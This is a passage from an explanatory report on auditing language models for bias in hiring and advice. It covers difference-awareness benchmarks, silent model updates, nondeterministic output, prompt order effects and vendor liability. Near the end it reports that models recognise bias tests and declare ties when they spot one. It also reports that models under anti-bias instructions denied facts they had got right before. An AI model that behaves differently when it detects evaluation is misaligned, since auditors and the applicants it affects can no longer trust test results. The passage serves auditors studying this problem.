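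- Fairness through unawareness would require training text without protected attributes, but these run all through ordinary language. Deleting "Portugal" from a story about a traveller who finds South America easy removes the point of the story.
- Group criteria need a defined population. A lender can name its applicants, but a general-purpose model serves countless populations and tasks, and no useful model can be fair for every possible mix of people.
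- Individual fairness needs a measure of similarity, and counterfactual fairness a causal model, for every one of those tasks.
- Removing information about sex from the whole model might suit lending but would harm medical advice, where pregnancy can matter.
- Standards for search engines ask whether websites get a fair share of visitors. A language model that answers the question itself may send visitors to none of them.

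The argument is convincing against any general certificate of fairness. It is weaker against narrow claims, such as that one prompt treats applicants for one job alike, and Anthis and colleagues recommend testing in specific contexts. They also want developers to share information about how people use their models and to design evaluations with those affected. Because people cannot test every use by hand, they suggest using AI to help, but warn that it may have the same blind spots as the model under test.

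Researchers often make advice measurable by restricting the model's answer. Tonneau and colleagues, for example, asked for only "yes", "no" or a salary figure. This lets researchers compare groups in the usual way, but real advice is usually paragraphs long and can differ in tone, detail or what it leaves out. Keita and colleagues counted types of words in the models' written recommendations and found more warmth and fewer signs of initiative in those for women. Most of this difference corresponded to the adjectives the researchers had put into the résumés.

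### When identical treatment is wrong

Paired tests assume that the answer should stay the same when the group changes. This assumption holds for most hiring decisions but not for many questions of fact. It also fails for some hiring decisions. For example, US law allows a synagogue to prefer Jewish candidates when hiring an executive director, and a model that tells it to ignore religion gives bad advice.

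Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, built eight sets of 2,000 questions to test this. In half of the questions the correct answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it does not. Suppose a model makes 600 correct distinctions in the first 1,000 questions of a set and 200 unwarranted ones in the other 1,000. It gets two scores:

difference awareness = 600/1,000 = 0.60

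contextual awareness = 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75

The researchers tested ten models from 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored between 0.95 and 1 on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. Some models then denied facts they had previously got right, such as the overrepresentation of women in a certain occupation.

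Four of the eight sets concern values rather than facts, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. A company may reasonably reject some of those answers, but the factual sets are harder to dismiss. An instruction that helps a model screen CVs can make the same model worse at explaining discrimination law, so a company should not copy one anti-bias prompt into every product.

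### What is harder to audit

A supplier can change the model behind a service without telling its customers. Gao and colleagues compared named releases rather than silent updates, but they found that the gap changed across successive OpenAI models, from 2.1 points in favour of White names to 0.6 points in favour of Black names, and then to almost nothing. Ul Haq and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation after each update. A company that might not be told about updates can request a fixed version and rerun the same paired CVs every week.

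A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, which makes past decisions difficult to reproduce. Setting the model's randomness to zero helps, but Vohra and Ravikiran note that it does not guarantee identical output. Ul Haq and colleagues could not change this setting on the GPT-6 models with reasoning switched on. The decision log therefore has to contain the full prompt and the answer. An auditor should also repeat each test several times and compare the gap between groups with the variation between identical runs.

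The prompt is part of the system under audit. In Vohra and Ravikiran's tests, rewording the instructions had no detectable effect, but being listed first moved a candidate up about a tenth of a place, as much as any difference between groups. Karvonen and Marks changed the prompt's content, which had a much larger effect than rewording. An audit should use the employer's real prompt, including the company description and selection rules, and shuffle the order of candidates.

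Models can also recognise when they are being tested for bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank identical applications under different names, the models always declared a tie. Asked about the purpose of the task, they described a test of fairness or bias in 89% of their answers, compared with only 2% when the applications varied in quality. Ties between identical applications are therefore poor evidence of how a model ranks real applicants.

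Responsibility is split between developer and employer, as it is for any bought-in system, but the employer also shapes a language model's behaviour by writing the prompt. Separate checks by the two can miss a combined effect. Suppose a vendor's model screens applicants with a selection-rate ratio of 0.85, and the employer's language model then screens those who remain with the same ratio, against the same group. Each stage meets the four-fifths rule, but the combined ratio is 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

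US courts are now considering how far vendors are responsible for such results. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software to employers, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling means that vendors, as well as their customers, may have to defend such software in court, but it does not establish that Workday's software discriminated.
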